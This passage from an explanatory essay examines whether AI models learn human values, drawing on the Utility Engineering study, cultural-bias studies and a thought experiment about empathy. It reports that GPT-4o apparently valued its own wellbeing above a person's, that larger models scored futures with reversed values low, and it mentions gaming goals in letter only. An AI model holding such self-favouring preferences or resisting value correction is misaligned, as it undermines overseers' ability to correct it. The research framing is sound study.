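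But Millidge thought that forming the concepts was probably the easiest part of the problem. Developers also have to train the system to pursue those concepts, and then make sure that it doesn't technically satisfy them while defeating their purpose. He considered it unsettled whether existing training methods could reliably make a system pursue them. He, Yudkowsky and Soares could all accept that an AI will understand kindness, and they differ mostly over how hard it will be to make it kind, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

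### What human history can and cannot predict

Two learners might end up with different values because they differ in architecture, reward or experience. Architecture is how a learner's brain or network is built. Reward is what the learner finds good or bad at the start, or what its trainers reinforce.

| Learners compared | Architecture | Reward | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Roman landowner and a modern reader | nearly the same | inborn and nearly the same | very different |
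| Wari' elders and their grandchildren | nearly the same | inborn and nearly the same | different, within one society |
| A person and a language model | different | inborn in the person, trained in the model | partly shared, since the model learns from human records but does not live a human life |
| Two language models from different companies | usually similar | trained separately, often with similar aims | much of the same text |

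Across human history, mainly the last column varies. People with nearly the same brain and the same inborn rewards have acquired opposite attitudes to slavery or burial. We can therefore predict that if two copies of an AI go on learning from different experiences, their identical design will not guarantee that they keep the same values.

History tells us much less about what happens when the architecture and the reward change, because they have hardly varied. Suppose a person's concern for strangers depends on inborn empathy and on how many stories about strangers he has heard, and that everyone has an empathy of 1 (the numbers are invented). Two simple rules then fit people equally well:

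concern = empathy × stories

concern = empathy + stories − 1

Under both rules, someone who has heard ten stories has a concern of 10 and someone who has heard two has a concern of 2, so experience accounts for every difference between people. For a machine with no empathy that has read ten stories, the first rule predicts a concern of 0 and the second a concern of 9. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something like the first rule, and evidence about people with normal empathy cannot show whether they are right.

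People who lack normal empathy are the nearest thing to a test. Those with strong psychopathic traits grow up among the same stories as everyone else and can usually say which acts other people consider wrong, but this knowledge moves them less. This suggests that a learner can acquire the concept of a value from its culture and still not care about it. The evidence is limited because these people's brains are like other people's in nearly every other way, and because their trouble could lie in how they learn from punishment as well as in empathy.

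A language model's experience also differs from a person's because it leaves out what people didn't write down. For most of history, slaveholders wrote far more than slaves did. This may not matter much for what a model learns about slavery, because modern writing condemns it so often. But for a practice that future generations will condemn and ours does not, nearly all the text would favor the wrong view.

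### Whether models' preferences are growing alike

Researchers can now examine machines' preferences directly, or at least their answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. Eighteen of the models were open for anyone to download and five were proprietary. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options reversed and used the combined answers to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other.

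They then gave each outcome *x* an average score μ(*x*), called its utility, and a variance σ²(*x*) to allow for inconsistent answers. According to their formula, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* scores 1.0, *y* scores 0.2 and each has a variance of 0.25, the model should choose *x* about 87 percent of the time.

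A single set of scores can predict the answers well only if the answers are fairly consistent, and in larger models they were. The largest models gave circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 percent of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled.

More capable models also tended to have more similar utility scores, even when they belonged to different families. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence. They measured capability by results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

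Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train large models on much of the same text. Huemer would also expect it if there were moral truths that better thinkers are more likely to find, but shared text is a simpler explanation. The shared text raises Galton's problem again. If the scores of the 23 models had a correlation of 0.8 with one another (an invented figure), the formula for related societies would give 23 / (1 + 22 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent learners. Developers also train their models to be similar kinds of helpful assistant, which could make the models more alike whatever text they were trained on.

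Part of the trend may come from more consistent answers rather than a change in preferences. Smaller models answer less consistently, and random variation in answers lowers the measured correlation between two models. Suppose two models' underlying scores correlate at 0.9. If each model's measured scores have a reliability of 0.4, where 1 would mean no random error, the measured correlation will be about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the reliability rises to 0.9, the measured correlation will rise to about 0.81, even though the underlying preferences haven't changed.

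The values the models converged on also count against the idea that they were discovering moral truth. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from one set of choices that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and from another set that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people of any culture would defend either judgement. If the estimates are right, similar training text does not guarantee human values even when it makes models resemble one another.

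However, the estimates depend on a further step. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of *N* lives in a country follows the curve

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

in which *a* measures how much the number of lives matters and *b* how much the country does. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them depends only on the gap in *b* divided by *a*. A model can therefore arrive at the same rate of ten to one in very different ways (the numbers are invented, with a variance of 1 for every outcome).

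| | Model that cares a lot | Model that is nearly indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, effect of the number of lives | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gap in *b* between the countries | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Chance of choosing one Japanese life over one American life | 95% | 56% |
| Chance of choosing ten lives over one in the same country | 95% | 56% |
| Exchange rate | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The second model answers almost at random, and its ten-to-one rate arises mostly because the number of lives has little effect on its answers. Larger models were usually decisive, so GPT-4o's answers are probably not this close to random, but the exchange rate alone does not show whether a model is decisive or nearly random. The question also allowed only two answers, so a model that treated all lives as equal could express this only by choosing each option half the time.

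### Wording, and whose values the models resemble

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o may deny preferring the people of one country to those of another when asked directly. They consider its forced choices more revealing, but one could equally say that the direct answer is the model's value and the pattern of choices is an accident of the test.

Other researchers have found that results depend heavily on the method. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models a popular political questionnaire. The models' answers changed with how the researchers forced them to choose, and changed again when the models could reply freely. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell examined tests of which culture a model's values resemble. They found that results changed with the format of the questions, and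 that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others.

People's answers also shift with context, as those of Asch's students did, and nobody concludes that people have no values. But we can also watch what people do over many years, even when they must give something up, and we have little comparable evidence about a language model. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options to reduce one effect of wording, but this cannot show whether the scores would stay similar if the questions were asked in a quite different way.

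With that caution, several studies have similar findings about which people the models most resemble. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with people's answers to large international surveys. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) tested five GPT models, and all five answered like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

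Mazeika and colleagues compared language models with more than 30 American politicians and party averages on 150 policy proposals. The models clustered together on the left. However, the researchers had another language model imitate the politicians, so any error in the imitation would affect the comparison.

The large amount of English text, much of it written by Americans and Britons, is an obvious explanation for the Western pattern. The people who rate a model's answers during training may also shift it towards their own views. Neither explanation assumes that any intelligent learner would reach Western values. A model trained mainly on Hausa or Chinese text might have learned different values, as a child raised in a different society would.

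The models have nonetheless learned something about other cultures. When Tao and colleagues told the later models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81 percent of cases. Khan and colleagues found that such instructions had erratic effects, so the result may depend on the test. Where the instructions work, the model can represent the values of many societies, though by default it answers with those of one. A well-travelled person can likewise describe a Wari' funeral accurately and still choose burial for his own father.

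### Knowing a value and acting on it

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict a model's score for an outcome from the activity of its artificial neurons as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as scores calculated from the choices themselves. The activity therefore contains information about which outcomes the model will favour. This does not show that the model uses the information to choose, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

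They also tested something closer to behaviour by asking questions that a model could answer in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 percent of the time. This is far above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but many answers still did not match the scores. The questions also did not require a model to give up anything to save the painting it named.

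A similar gap between stated preferences and actions appears in Mazeika and colleagues' test of whether models would accept a change in their values. Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this does not mean that models at the time resisted such changes. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since released far more capable models that act with much less supervision, so the gap may have narrowed or widened.

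People also often know a value without acting on it. The Roman lawyers who kept slaves and the Quakers of Barbados both had something to lose by acting on what they knew. A language model has no property to lose, but it may have a similar conflict if its training rewarded pleasing the user or completing a task more strongly than being kind.

Mazeika and colleagues tried changing only which choices they reinforced in a model. They simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles based on the United States census, and trained the model to choose as the assembly did. Its political bias decreased, including in situations that the training had not covered. Nobody can perform this experiment on people, whose inborn rewards are already in place at birth. The result shows that trained reward can alter a model's stated preferences without new reading, but not how the model would act if keeping to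 the assembly's choices meant failing at a task.
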